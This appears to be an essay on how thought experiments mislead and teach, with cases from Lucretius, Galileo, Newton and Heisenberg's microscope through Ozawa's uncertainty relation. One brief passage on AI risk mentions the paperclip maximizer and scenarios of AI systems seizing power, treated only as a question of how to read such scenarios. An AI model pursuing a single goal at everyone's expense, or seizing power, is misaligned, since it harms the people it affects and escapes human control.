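# Misleading but useful thought experiments in science, philosophy and AI risk

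## What thought experiments are and how they can mislead

In a thought experiment, someone imagines a situation, works out what would happen and draws a conclusion. Physicists, philosophers, economists and lawyers all use thought experiments. Ancient Greek philosophers did too, although the term dates from 1811, when the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted introduced it. People come away from a thought experiment believing that they have learned something about the world, and sometimes they have. But a thought experiment involves no measurements that could correct them if they imagine something wrongly.

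Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of thought experiments. Tamar Gendler proposes that performing one means reasoning about a particular imagined case to confirm or disconfirm a theory, where the case is more specific than the conclusion. Stuart (2020), in *Thought Experiments*, points out that this leaves out cases that only illustrate a theory or only pose a question, such as whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after people have replaced every plank, one by one.

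To judge a thought experiment, it is more useful to know its parts than its definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), it has four parts: a setup, which sets out what the reader should imagine; a run, in which events unfold or somebody intervenes; an outcome; and a conclusion, which bears on a target claim. The target claim is the general statement that the thinker hopes to support, refute or explain. The thought experiment also rests on background assumptions, which the thinker often leaves unstated because they seem too obvious to mention.

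### The spear at the edge of space

The Roman poet Lucretius, in *De Rerum Natura* (1916 translation), a poem from the first century BC, argued that space is infinite. He asked his reader to suppose that it is finite, and to send a traveller to its furthest coast to throw a spear outward. Bokulich and Frappier, in *On the Identity of Thought Experiments*, trace the idea back to Archytas, a Greek thinker of the fourth century BC. Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

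1. Suppose that space is finite.
2. Then it has an outermost edge.
3. A traveller at the edge throws a spear outward. Either it flies on or something stops it.
4. If it flies on, there is space past the edge. If something stops it, that thing is past the edge and takes up space.
5. Either way the supposed edge was not the edge, and the same goes for any other edge that an opponent proposes.
6. So space has no edge.
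7. So space is infinite.

The second step fails because a finite space need not have an edge. The final step from "no edge" to "infinite" fails for the same reason. A circle is a one-dimensional space of finite length, and someone moving along it never reaches an end. The surface of a globe is a two-dimensional example. Space could have this kind of shape in three dimensions, and then the spear might fly forever, passing its starting point again and again. Lucretius wrote that "the chance for further flight prolongs forever the flight itself", and that could be true in a closed universe without making the universe infinite. The geometry that shows this came long after him, so it would be unfair to call the mistake careless.

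The fourth step is weaker. Bakker (2018), in *The End of Epicurean Infinity*, observes that the spear argument relies on a notion of limit that already seems to include a "beyond". Someone who thinks that space simply ends could answer that the spear stops because it has nowhere to go, even without a wall. This is hard to picture, which is probably part of why the spear argument is persuasive. Aristotle had already considered and rejected a version of the simpler argument that anything limited must be limited by something else.

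### Five ways of misleading

The spear thought experiment misleads because it relies on a false background assumption, and Lucretius's next argument has the same flaw. He reasoned that if space had a floor, all matter would long ago have sunk to it and lain there in a heap. This assumes that everything falls in one direction along parallel lines. Bakker shows that Lucretius defends this assumption only later in the poem, and that his defence presupposes infinite space. The argument is therefore circular as well as based on false physics.

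In other cases the setup itself is impossible. In 1586 Simon Stevin, a Flemish engineer, imagined a chain draped over a frictionless triangular prism and asked whether it would slide. With its ends joined underneath, the chain forms a loop. If the loop slid at all, it would slide forever, making the prism a perpetual motion machine, which Stevin took to be impossible. So the loop stays still. The part that hangs below is symmetrical and pulls equally on both sides, so removing it changes nothing, and the original chain must stay still too. Nobody can make a frictionless prism, but imagining one helps the argument, because on a rough prism friction might hold the chain in place even if the weights didn't balance. The thought experiment could mislead a builder who expected a real ramp to behave like the prism.

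A thought experiment can mislead when its imagined outcome is doubtful. Isaac Newton held that space exists independently of the things in it, and he argued for this partly by imagining two spheres joined by a cord in an otherwise empty universe. He reasoned that if the spheres rotate, the cord stays taut, and since there is nothing else for them to rotate against, they must be rotating with respect to space itself. The physicist Ernst Mach disagreed about the outcome, saying that the tension in the cord would pull the spheres together. He also disputed Newton's argument from a spinning bucket, in which the water climbs the sides. Mach argued that the water would also climb if the bucket were at rest and a thick, massive ring turned around it. No one can test what the spheres would do in an empty universe, but Mach's replies can weaken Newton's argument even if they are wrong. The Stanford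 Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such replies to a courtroom defence, which only has to be plausible enough to leave a reasonable doubt.

The imagined outcome of a thought experiment can also be correct but fail to generalize. Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing other parts and nothing that explained perception, so Leibniz argued that a mechanism could not think. He was probably right about what the visitor would see. The philosopher Roy Sorensen, who wrote a 1992 book on thought experiments, objected that the argument assumes whatever is true of the whole must show up in the parts. A visitor to an enlarged brain would presumably not find perceptions there either.

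Finally, a thought experiment can be sound and still mislead if its audience mistakes its point. In 1935 Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat shut in a steel chamber with a speck of radioactive material so small that in one hour perhaps one atom decays or, with equal probability, none does. A decay releases a hammer that breaks a flask of poison, which kills the cat. On the interpretation of quantum theory associated with the physicist Niels Bohr, the description of the chamber after an hour mixes the living and the dead cat in equal parts. Schrödinger meant this as an objection to the interpretation because he found the consequence intolerable, but popular retellings often present it as a marvel he believed in.

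These five categories overlap, and it would be a mistake to rely on them too heavily. *Feldman on Sorensen's Thought Experiments* criticizes this kind of sorting. Sorensen had classified Leibniz's mill under "perspectival illusions", and Feldman could not see why it did not belong equally well under supposing too much. He doubted that naming fallacies helps anyone judge a case. That seems fair about the names, but the distinctions are useful in practice because each category points to a different part of the thought experiment to check. For example, changing the setup will not fix a bad inference.

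### What people use them for

Some thought experiments only illustrate a result that calculation also gives. Newton imagined a cannon on a mountain firing balls farther and farther until one falls all the way around the Earth, as the Moon does. The cannon makes the result easy to grasp. Other thought experiments support a theory, refute one, or explore what follows from an idea when nobody yet knows the answer. James Clerk Maxwell's demon, a tiny creature sorting fast molecules from slow ones, has served several of these purposes.

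In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper distinguished three uses of thought experiments. The heuristic use explains or suggests an idea. For example, imagining a piece of gold cut into ever smaller parts until no further cut is possible conveys the idea of an atom. The critical use attacks a theory. Popper's model was Galileo's argument against Aristotle's view that heavier bodies naturally fall faster. Suppose a big stone falls at eight units of speed and a small one at four. On Aristotle's view, the two tied together should fall slower than eight, because the small stone holds the big one back, but also faster than eight, because the pair is heavier than the big stone alone. The apologetic use defends a theory against a critical thought experiment. Popper distrusted this use because a defender can easily slip in whatever special assumptions the defence needs.

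His remedy was a rule that any idealization (a deliberate falsehood that simplifies the case) used in an argument must be a concession to the opponent, or at least something the opponent accepts. His example was Carnot's cycle, an imaginary heat engine without the losses of real ones. Every idealization in it makes the engine more efficient. An opponent who thinks that an engine can produce work without passing heat from a hotter body to a colder one cannot reasonably object to these idealizations, since they all favour the opponent's side. Even with them, the engine cannot produce work without that transfer of heat.

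Popper thought that Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen had kept to the rule about concessions in their 1935 argument with Bohr. They described two particles that interact and then separate, so that a measurement on one lets a physicist calculate the position or the momentum of the other, distant particle. Bohr did not challenge their idealizations. Popper also stressed that they meant to refute only certain interpretations of the uncertainty formulae, not the formulae themselves. His case against apologetic uses of thought experiments comes entirely from quantum physics, and it is unclear how far the suspicion should extend beyond it, but the rule about concessions seems to merit wider use.

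Sorensen's *Precis of Thought Experiments* sorts thought experiments by logical form. It treats each one as a way to expose an inconsistency, following one of two patterns. A necessity refuter challenges a statement for ruling out something possible, while a possibility refuter challenges a statement for allowing something impossible.

The standard example of a necessity refuter comes from the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 attacked the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones will get a particular job and that Jones is carrying ten coins. Smith infers that whoever gets the job is carrying ten coins. Jones does not get the job, but the man who does also happens to be carrying ten coins. Smith's belief is justified, but true only by luck. In the table, □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", and A □→ B means "if A were so, B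 would be so".

| Step | Form | Gettier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source statement | S | Knowledge is justified true belief. |
| What it makes necessary | S → □I | Necessarily, anyone with a justified true belief has knowledge. |
| What would follow | (I ∧ C) □→ W | If so, and if Smith's justified belief were true only by luck, Smith would know it by luck. |
| Absurdity | ¬◇W | Nobody can know something when it is true only by luck. |
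| Possibility of the case | ◇C | A justified belief can be true only by luck. |

A possibility refuter differs in two lines. S implies only that I is possible, and the last line becomes "if I is possible, then I and C are possible together." An example is the old puzzle of whether an omnipotent God could make a stone too heavy for God to lift.

Sorensen held that the five statements contradict one another, so a critic must reject at least one. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, proved that all five can be true together because of how the "would follow" line works. They adopt the philosopher David Lewis's account of such conditionals, on which "if A were so, B would be so" counts as true by default when every possible situation containing A is too unlike the actual world to be relevant. Getting a contradiction requires the further premise that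 if the imagined situation is possible and would lead to W, then W is possible. A critic who makes the familiar complaint that a case is too far-fetched can therefore accept Sorensen's five statements and reject the added premise.

Feldman had a different reservation, that some thought experiments only show that something is possible. He wondered whether the best available action could ever be at least mildly harmful to everyone affected, and found that it could, in a choice between evils. Nobody had denied this, so there was no paradox to begin with, though the example can be forced into Sorensen's pattern.

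A flaw matters only to the uses that depend on the flawed part. The spear fails as a proof that space is infinite, but it still works against an opponent who believes in a wall at the end of the universe, because that opponent has already granted the edge and now has to explain what lies behind the wall. The flawed argument may also be more useful for exploration than a sound one, since finding the bad step leads straight to the idea of a space that is finite and has no edge. Newton's cannon is an easier case because his conclusion rests on the calculation, and the gun only illustrates it. No gun of his day could have put a ball into orbit, and the air would have slowed the ball anyway. Those objections would have needed an answer if the gun had been Newton's only evidence about the Moon.

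### Models, stories and forecasts

An idealized model also contains deliberate falsehoods, but it can be quite general, whereas a thought experiment always seems to concern a particular situation. El Skaf and Stuart (2025) add in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments* that a thought experiment becomes a real experiment if someone carries it out, while a model built out of metal is still a model. A work of fiction need not have a target claim, though philosophers have argued that some novels, including *Animal Farm*, count as thought experiments.

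*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) says that an author chooses the situation in a thought experiment because it captures the relevant features, regardless of how likely it is to happen. Unlike a forecast, a thought experiment makes no claim about what will happen or how probable it is, so it can't be scored against events.

That line is harder to maintain when the imagined case is about the future, as in writing on AI risk. The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI system that pursues the single goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else. Other writers describe whole sequences of events by which AI systems might seize power. Readers can take such a scenario as a how-possibly explanation (an account of how something could come about), as proof that at least one route to disaster is open, or as a prediction. A false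 detail that is harmless on one reading can undermine the whole scenario on another. We therefore need to ask when a misleading case is still worth using, and in which of these three ways we should read scenarios about AI.

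## How an imagined case can teach something about the real world

In 1964 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn published an essay on how thought experiments can lead to new knowledge of the world. A real experiment can teach us about nature because it involves actual things, which may behave in ways nobody expected. A thought experiment brings in no new data, yet scientists sometimes learn something new about the world from one.

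An explanation of how thought experiments teach us about the world also has to account for the ones that fail. Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, compares these failures to real experiments that give a wrong result. In 1921 the physicist D. C. Miller reported evidence that the Earth moves through an invisible medium called the ether. Einstein did not believe the result and suggested that tiny temperature differences in the equipment could have produced it. Norton thinks we should likewise be able to find what went wrong inside a failed thought experiment, rather than just note that its conclusion was false.

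### Galileo's falling bodies

Philosophers have mostly fought over this puzzle on one case, Galileo's tied stones, which Popper took as his model of a critical thought experiment. Picha (2011), in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*, sets out a reconstruction that runs roughly like this:

1. Aristotle's rule: a body's speed of fall in a given medium, such as air, is proportional to its weight.
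2. So if a large stone falls at eight, a stone of half its weight falls at four.
3. Tied together, they fall more slowly than eight, because the slower stone holds the faster one back.
4. But the pair weighs one and a half times as much as the large stone, so by Aristotle's rule it falls at twelve.
5. It cannot fall both faster and more slowly than eight, so Aristotle's rule is false.
6. So all stones fall at the same speed.

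Everything up to the rejection of Aristotle's rule is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes an assumption by deriving a contradiction from it. The final line then replaces the rule with a new theory. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2007), in *On poor and not so poor thought experiments*, consider the case one of the best ever devised for refuting Aristotle. But they find a serious flaw in it as an argument that all bodies fall at the same rate, because it relies on the unstated assumption that a body's rate of fall depends only on its weight.

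With that assumption added, the final line follows. Let v(w) be the speed of a falling body of weight w, and suppose that v never decreases as w increases. Take a light body of weight l and a heavy one of weight h, and suppose that v(l) is less than v(h). Tied together, they should fall more slowly than v(h), because the light one holds the heavy one back. But the pair weighs l + h, which is more than h, so its speed cannot be below v(h). The two speeds therefore can't differ, whichever weights we pick, and v is constant. Norton supplied the missing premise in this way. He also pointed out, as Picha reports, that Galileo's text doesn't contain it, and that Galileo's stones fall through a medium, where shape also affects speed.

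Two small balls of equal size sinking through honey show what happens without the assumption. Each soon settles to a steady speed proportional to its weight (less the buoyancy of the honey), so Aristotle's rule is right about them. Suppose the heavy ball sinks at a speed of eight and the light one at four. Tied side by side, they would sink at about six. The pair is heavier than the heavy ball but meets about twice the resistance. There is no contradiction, because speed depends on size as well as weight. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2004), in *Galileo and prior philosophy*, describe several situations in which Aristotle is closer to the truth than Galileo. They add that even in a vacuum, bodies near the Earth do not all fall at exactly the same rate.

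Brown thinks highly of Galileo's last step, but Brown's own example in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* reveals a different gap. If red things fell faster than blue things, no contradiction would arise, because tying two red things together would not make anything redder. Galileo's reasoning can rule out only that falling speed depends on properties that add up when two bodies are joined, such as weight and volume. Physicists once proposed a "fifth force" that would make bodies fall at slightly different rates depending on their chemical composition. Two pieces of aluminium tied together are no more aluminium than one piece, so it seems that thinking about tied stones could not rule out such a force and that somebody had to measure whether it existed.

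Galileo's own use of the thought experiment also counts against the last step. According to *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* (El Skaf, 2018), Galileo began with the tied stones when defending two different theories of free fall, one in the 1590s and another in 1638. In the earlier theory, a body's speed depended on its density. He could hardly have held that theory if the thought experiment had established on its own that all bodies fall alike.

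Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, doubts that the case even refutes Aristotle. That doubt seems too harsh if Aristotle meant his rule to cover every body in a given medium, including tied pairs. But an Aristotelian could begin a defence with the honey example, because the rule could survive for bodies of the same size and shape.

A real test is much less delicate. By 1605 Simon Stevin, the engineer who imagined the chain on the prism, had dropped two balls, one ten times as heavy as the other, from a height of 30 feet onto a plank. By Aristotle's rule, the lighter ball should have fallen only about three feet when the heavier one landed. Stevin heard the two impacts as a single sound. That result refutes Aristotle's rule for falls of this kind, and wind or air resistance could not plausibly explain such a large discrepancy. But it doesn't establish Galileo's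 replacement rule, because, as Brown notes, a cannonball released together with a musket ball will reach the ground first.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Norton answers Kuhn's puzzle by arguing that a thought experiment is just an ordinary argument presented in a picturesque way. Whatever we learn from it about nature was already in the premises, which we know from experience, sometimes without ever having put them into words. Norton makes two separate claims. The first is that anybody can rewrite a thought experiment as an argument that supports the conclusion equally well. The second, which is partly about psychology, is that performing a thought experiment consists only of going through the argument. He does not require the argument to be deductive or formal.

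On this account, thought experiments go wrong the way arguments do, through a false premise or a bad inference. That fits Galileo's case well, since writing out the steps exposes the missing premise about weight.

Norton (2004) gives a harder example in *On Thought Experiments*. In special relativity, a moving object is shorter along its direction of motion. Someone cuts a long rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of the same size, and then sends the rod gliding at a slant towards the slot, keeping the two parallel. Measured from the plate, the rod is moving, so it has shrunk and passes through easily. Measured from the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot has shrunk and the rod no longer fits. The rod can't both pass through and fail to, and the obvious way to resolve the contradiction is to conclude that moving objects don't really shrink.

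That conclusion is wrong because it assumes that the rod and the slot are parallel from both points of view. In relativity, if they are parallel from the plate's point of view, they are at an angle to each other from the rod's, and the angle lets the longer rod pass through the shorter slot. The story leads readers to suspect the shrinking, because it is strange, rather than the assumption about angles, which hardly anyone would think to question.

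Brown objects that a successful reconstruction doesn't establish what people were originally doing. Most of us judge which of two people is bigger by looking at them. Even if the bigger person always contains more molecules, it doesn't follow that we judge size by counting molecules. He also offers a picture as evidence. Rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n squares, stacked together, form a staircase. The staircase fills half of an n-by-n square, plus n half-squares that stick out past the diagonal, so the sum of the first n numbers is n²/2 + n/2. The usual proof is by induction, which shows that if the formula holds for one number, it holds for the next. When Brown asked audiences of mathematicians whether they could see the induction in the picture, about half said yes and half said no.

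This seems to me a fair objection to Norton's psychological claim, and Cooper (2005) makes a similar one in *Thought Experiments*. We can imagine a square peg and see, without considering any premises, that it won't go through a round hole of the same diameter. The objection is weaker against Norton's claim about justification. He asks us to imagine an electric motor driving a generator, which feeds current back to the motor, with a shiny brass meter that shows power to spare. This perpetual motion machine won't work however detailed our picture of it is, so something other than vividness must explain why we can trust the image of the peg but not the image of the machine.

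Brown proposes that a few special thought experiments, above all Galileo's, give us direct insight into the laws of nature. He takes laws to be relations between abstract properties that exist outside space and time, and he suggests that we can perceive them with the mind's eye, much as some philosophers think mathematicians perceive numbers and sets. He argues that Galileo used no new data in moving from Aristotle's theory to his own, and that the new theory isn't a truth of logic, since how fast things fall could have depended on their colour.

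Brown accepts that this kind of perception can go wrong, as eyesight can. Norton replies that we know a great deal about when eyesight fails. It gets worse in dim light, for example, and covering one eye spoils our sense of depth. Nobody has comparable knowledge of when the perception of laws fails. Galileo's case illustrates the difficulty, because the insight is supposed to come at the last step, which is the flawed one. Brown could answer that all bodies do fall alike in a vacuum, at least very nearly, so Galileo glimpsed a real law. But Galileo's stones were falling through a medium, and nothing in the experience of imagining them indicates that the insight applies only in a vacuum.

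Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, locates the extra contribution earlier, at the point where we reject Aristotle's rule. A contradiction only tells us that something has to go. As Picha explains, Gendler lists several ways for a determined Aristotelian to keep the rule:

- Tied bodies have no definite speed of fall.
- Tied bodies have no definite weight.
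- Two bodies that have merely been tied together follow one law, and two that have fused into a single body follow another.
- The speed and weight of the pair depend on how firmly the bodies are connected.

Someone who pictures two stones on a string dismisses all of these at once, while someone working from the bare argument has to add premises to exclude them, such as the principle that the number of objects we choose to count makes no physical difference. Gendler concludes that reasoning about the imagined stones can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information would not. Gendler's later paper, *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004), suggests that a mental image can sometimes work almost like an observation, fallible but reliable enough in certain contexts to justify a belief.

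Picha replies that the bare argument looks weak only because Gendler's version of it is too short, and that a fuller version without any particular stones justifies the conclusion just as well. Norton answers with the rod and slot, where imagining the situation led people to give up the wrong assumption. In Galileo's case too, the ease with which we dismiss a way out of the contradiction may be little evidence against it. The idea that speed depends on how things are connected sounds silly with stones and string, but a skydiver who opens a parachute changes only the arrangement of the load, and falls far more slowly. Gendler is probably right about how people reach their verdict on the stones, but whether that verdict is justified depends on facts about air resistance that the image leaves out.

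Kuhn thought that in ordinary times scientists notice things that don't fit their theories, pay little attention and half forget them. A well-designed thought experiment brings the memory back, and so can reveal what he called "nature's failure to conform to a previously held set of expectations". It can also suggest how to revise the concepts behind those expectations. He discussed Galileo's thought experiments about speed, which forced Aristotelians to separate average speed from speed at an instant. A runner can win a race and still be moving more slowly than the loser at the finish, so a single concept of "faster" applies to both runners.

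The tied stones fit this account reasonably well, since anyone who had dropped a large and a small stone had seen them land at nearly the same time. Ernst Mach had similarly proposed that thought experiments draw on a store of "instinctive knowledge" from past experience. If so, they should be least trustworthy where our experience is narrow. People who have only watched things fall through air, for example, have little relevant experience for judging what happens in a vacuum. Cooper points out that Einstein can't have been drawing on memory when, at sixteen, he wondered what he would see if he caught up with a beam of light. Kuhn accepted that his account might not cover every thought experiment.

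Other philosophers, including Nancy Nersessian and Nenad Miščević, hold that a thought experimenter builds a mental model of the situation and runs it. In Cooper's version, the thinker answers a series of "what if" questions and adjusts their picture of the world to fit the answers. If the result is consistent, the situation is possible, and if every attempt ends in contradiction, it isn't. In Galileo's thought experiment, the thinker tries to build a world in which speed is proportional to weight, ties two stones together, and finds no speed the pair could have.

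This version makes it easy to see that a thinker may go wrong by stopping before making all the adjustments that the questions require. A model that includes only weight leads to a contradiction about the tied stones, but adding size and resistance gives consistent results for the balls in honey. Norton thinks mental models are compatible with his view. If we know that a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to its right, we can picture the table and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. But the picture is reliable only because any three objects in a row would give the same result, and Norton counts a reusable pattern like that as a kind of logic.

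Norton's method seems the most useful for finding mistakes, even for someone who rejects his theory of what goes on in the mind. Whether an image, a memory or a glimpse of a law persuades Galileo's readers, the honey example depends on a premise, and we had to write that premise down to see that it was false.

### Counter thought experiments

A counter thought experiment reaches the opposite conclusion to another thought experiment by steps that look equally natural. Norton gives the example of a helicopter rotor that pushes a mass m of air downward each second at speed v, producing a lift of mv. If we double the rotor's radius, so that it sweeps four times the area, and halve its speed of rotation, it moves 2m of air each second at v/2, and the lift is still mv. If we keep repeating this, in the limit an infinitely large rotor that isn't turning still holds up the helicopter. But we could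 also start with a small rotor at rest, which produces no lift, and keep doubling its size. In the limit we get the same infinite, motionless rotor, this time with no lift.

Each step of the first argument is correct for a rotor of finite size. Norton finds the mistake in the assumption that endless doubling leads to a physically possible system. Lift requires a current of air, and in the limit there is none. Without the second argument, a reader might well know that the first was wrong but not know where to look for the mistake.

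In Newton's bucket experiment, a bucket of water hangs from a twisted rope. When somebody lets go, the bucket spins, but at first the water stays still and its surface is flat. Friction gradually sets the water turning until it spins as fast as the bucket, and by then its surface is curved, even though the water is no longer moving relative to the bucket. Newton inferred that motion relative to the bucket can't cause the curve, and concluded that the water must be rotating relative to space itself.

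Anyone with a bucket and a rope can check that the water climbs the sides. Mach's reply, which imagines a bucket with walls several leagues thick, accepts this result and challenges what Newton inferred from it. Newton had shown only that turning relative to a small, light bucket makes no difference to the water. Turning relative to an enormous mass might still affect it, and the real water is also turning relative to all the stars. Philosophers usually take Mach's reply to block Newton's conclusion without establishing the opposite one. In Norton's terms, the reply exposes the premise that if the bucket doesn't matter, no other body does.

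### What makes a thought experiment poor

In a 2003 paper, Peijnenburg and Atkinson proposed two signs of a poor thought experiment, that it triggers conflicting intuitions or that it assumes the conclusion it is supposed to establish. Lucretius's spear might have the second flaw, if his notion of a limit already includes something beyond it. Peijnenburg and Atkinson argued that most thought experiments in philosophy and some in physics are poor, and that physics has had more success with the method. Cohnitz (2004), in *When are Discussions of Thought Experiments Poor Ones?*, objected that they had misdescribed both what philosophers disagree about and the history of physics.

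Part of the exchange concerned Newton's bucket and a similar case from Einstein, who imagined two fluid bodies, one a sphere and the other an ellipsoid, and asked what could explain the difference. Newton would have attributed it to rotation relative to absolute space, while Einstein attributed it to the influence of the other matter in the universe, an idea known as Mach's Principle. Peijnenburg and Atkinson saw two people drawing opposite conclusions from essentially the same thought experiment. Cohnitz replied that Newton and Einstein agreed about what happens in the imagined case. They disagreed about how best to explain it, and scientists often face rival explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

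Peijnenburg and Atkinson answered that neither explanation has any empirical content, so there is no evidence for them to fit. Einstein tried to build Mach's Principle into general relativity and later admitted that he had failed. Peijnenburg and Atkinson may be right about the principle as a whole, but their claim goes too far if it also covers Mach's thick-walled bucket. General relativity predicts that a massive rotating shell would slightly drag the water inside it, so the question of what the walls would do has a physical answer.

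Cohnitz made the same kind of objection about philosophers' thought experiments on consciousness, such as Mary the colour scientist and the zombies, arguing that people share the intuition but disagree about what follows from it. Peijnenburg and Atkinson replied that if philosophers draw opposite conclusions from an intuition, they are in effect disagreeing about the intuition. Cohnitz's position seems stronger. Two doctors can agree on what an X-ray shows and disagree on the diagnosis, and telling them that they disagree about the X-ray would not help. Someone trying to repair a thought experiment needs to know whether to re-examine the imagined outcome or the inference from it.

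Peijnenburg and Atkinson have the stronger case on Galileo. Cohnitz had written that an empirical test could not have settled the matter in the way the thought experiment did, and they replied by citing Stevin's experiment with falling balls. They also corrected Cohnitz's statement that they considered Galileo's argument poor. By their criteria it isn't, since it neither triggers conflicting intuitions nor begs the question. But those criteria have a sizeable gap, because Galileo's argument meets both and can still lead people to believe, from imagining two stones tied together, that everything falls at the same rate.

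## Heisenberg's microscope and Einstein's photon box

Two famous thought experiments from the early years of quantum mechanics contain mistakes that physicists have since examined in detail. Teachers still use Werner Heisenberg's gamma-ray microscope (1927) to introduce the uncertainty principle. Einstein's photon box (1930) became the best-known example of Bohr beating Einstein in an argument, although some physicists now doubt that Bohr won.

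Heisenberg had found the basic equations of quantum mechanics in 1925. They represented a particle's position q and momentum p (mass times velocity) by arrays of numbers called matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters: pq − qp = −iħ. Here i is the square root of −1, and ħ is h/2π, where h is Planck's constant, the very small number that sets the scale of quantum effects. With ordinary numbers, the left side would be zero. The equations correctly predicted the light that atoms emit, but it was unclear what it meant for a position to be a matrix. Schrödinger complained of the theory's "frightening, indeed repulsive, abstractness", and the microscope was part of Heisenberg's answer.

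### Seeing an electron with gamma rays

Suppose that someone uses a microscope to find an electron's position along a line x that runs across the field of view. Van Dyck (2004), in *The Roles of One Thought Experiment in Interpreting Quantum Mechanics*, derives the limit on this measurement roughly as follows:

1. Light of wavelength λ bounces off the electron into the lens. The lens collects light that leaves the electron at an angle of up to ε on either side of the microscope's axis.
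2. Light is a wave, so the image is slightly blurry, and the microscope can locate the electron only to within Δx = λ/(2 sin ε). Gamma rays have an extremely short wavelength, so with them Δx can be tiny.
3. Light also comes in particles, called photons, each with momentum h/λ. When a photon bounces off the electron, the electron recoils.
4. The photon may have passed through any part of the lens. Its momentum along x therefore lies somewhere between −(h/λ) sin ε and +(h/λ) sin ε, so the electron's recoil is uncertain by Δp = 2h sin ε/λ.
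5. Multiplying the two uncertainties gives Δx Δp = h.

A shorter wavelength or a wider lens locates the electron more precisely but makes its recoil less certain by the same factor, so the product of the two uncertainties stays the same.

Heisenberg's first version left out the fourth step. He argued only that the photon changes the electron's momentum abruptly, and that the change is greater for shorter wavelengths. But if we knew the direction in which the photon left, we could calculate even a large recoil and allow for it. We don't know the direction because the lens is wide, and a narrower lens would blur the image. Bohr pointed this out, and Heisenberg corrected the mistake in a note added in proof. *The Contextual Heisenberg Microscope* (2025) describes how he later tied the uncertainty to the ratio between the wavelength and the size of the aperture. Van Dyck mentions that Heisenberg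 had nearly failed his doctoral examination in 1923 because he couldn't answer questions about the resolving power of microscopes.

Critics object to the corrected version too. Van Dyck quotes the philosopher Mario Bunge, who called the reasoning fallacious because the formula for the blurriness of the image belongs to optics, not quantum mechanics. A more serious objection is that the story begins with an electron that has an exact position and momentum, which the photon then disturbs, whereas Heisenberg wanted to conclude that an electron never has both. Popper remarked that Heisenberg was trying to give a causal explanation of why causal explanations are impossible. Readers can easily conclude that the electron has exact values all along and that observing it disturbs them.

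### Spread, error and disturbance

The uncertainty principle in modern textbooks is a theorem about something else. In 1927 Earle Kennard proved that σ(x)σ(p) ≥ ħ/2 for every quantum state, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. To check this, we could prepare a large number of electrons in the same way, then measure position on half of them and momentum on the other half. No electron undergoes two measurements, so the position measurements can't have disturbed the momentum results, yet the two spreads still obey the limit. Howard Robertson extended the theorem to any two measurable quantities A and B:

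σ(A)σ(B) ≥ ½|⟨[A, B]⟩|

Here [A, B] means AB − BA, and the angle brackets stand for the average value in the state. For position and momentum, the right side is ħ/2. *100 ± Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (Conlon, Shajilal and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of limit preparation uncertainty, because it restricts which states anyone can prepare, and distinguishes it from measurement uncertainty, which restricts what a measurement can achieve.

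The microscope thought experiment concerns the error e(x) of a position measurement and the disturbance η(p) that the measurement causes to the momentum. *Heisenberg's original derivation of the uncertainty principle and its universally valid reformulations* (Ozawa, 2015) reports that textbooks up to the 1960s often presented e(x)η(p) ≥ ħ/2 as the physical meaning of Kennard's theorem. Ozawa argues that Heisenberg connected the two relations by assuming that a position measurement with error e(x) leaves the electron in a state whose position spread is at most e(x). By Kennard's theorem, the momentum spread afterwards must then be at least ħ/(2e(x)). Physicists widely accepted this assumption until the 1970s, but some ordinary measurements, such as counting photons, do not satisfy it.

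Ozawa also describes a measurement that breaks the supposed limit. A particle interacts briefly with a second particle, the probe. Afterwards the probe's position exactly equals the first particle's initial position, so the error is zero. The first particle leaves with a momentum equal and opposite to the probe's initial momentum. This changes the first particle's momentum by a finite amount, so the product of error and disturbance is zero.

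In 2003 Ozawa derived a relation that holds for every measurement:

e(A)η(B) + e(A)σ(B) + σ(A)η(B) ≥ ½|⟨[A, B]⟩|

- A is the quantity that the apparatus measures, and B is a quantity that it may disturb.
- e(A) is the root-mean-square difference between the reading and the value of A just before the measurement. (To get it, square the differences, average them and take the square root.)
- η(B) is the root-mean-square difference between B before the measurement and B after it.
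- σ(A) and σ(B) are the spreads of A and B in the state just before the measurement.
- The right side is the same as in Robertson's theorem.

If the error is zero, only σ(A)η(B) remains on the left. An exact measurement of A must still disturb B unless the right side is zero, but the disturbance can be small if A initially had a wide spread.

### The 2012 experiments and the reply

Two groups tested Ozawa's relation in 2012. At the Vienna University of Technology, Yuji Hasegawa's team measured the spin of neutrons along two directions. According to Scientific American's *One Thing Is Certain*, when either the error or the disturbance was close to zero, the other stayed finite, so their product fell below Heisenberg's limit, while Ozawa's inequality held. Lee Rozema and colleagues at the University of Toronto considered this test indirect because the Vienna team had inferred the disturbance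 from separate measurements.

The Toronto group worked with photons, and Gold (2015) reprints their paper in *Heisenberg's Microscope*. To see how much an apparatus disturbs a quantity, one has to know the quantity's value beforehand, but finding that value would normally disturb it too. The group avoided this problem with a weak measurement, which barely affects each photon and reveals very little about it, but gives useful averages over many photons.

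The quantities were three components of a photon's polarization, X, Y and Z, each with two possible values, +1 and −1. The group prepared photons for which Y was certain, which makes the right side of both relations 1. They then measured Z with an apparatus of adjustable strength and worked out the error in Z and the disturbance to X. In this setup the disturbance can't exceed √2, so the product of error and disturbance should approach zero as the Z measurement becomes exact. In practice the weak measurement and other imperfections lowered the limit from 1 to 0.80 ± 0.02. The product was below that limit at every setting, while Ozawa's sum never was. Gold also reports an objection by Christopher Ferrie and Joshua Combes, who argued that purely classical statistics could produce the same result.

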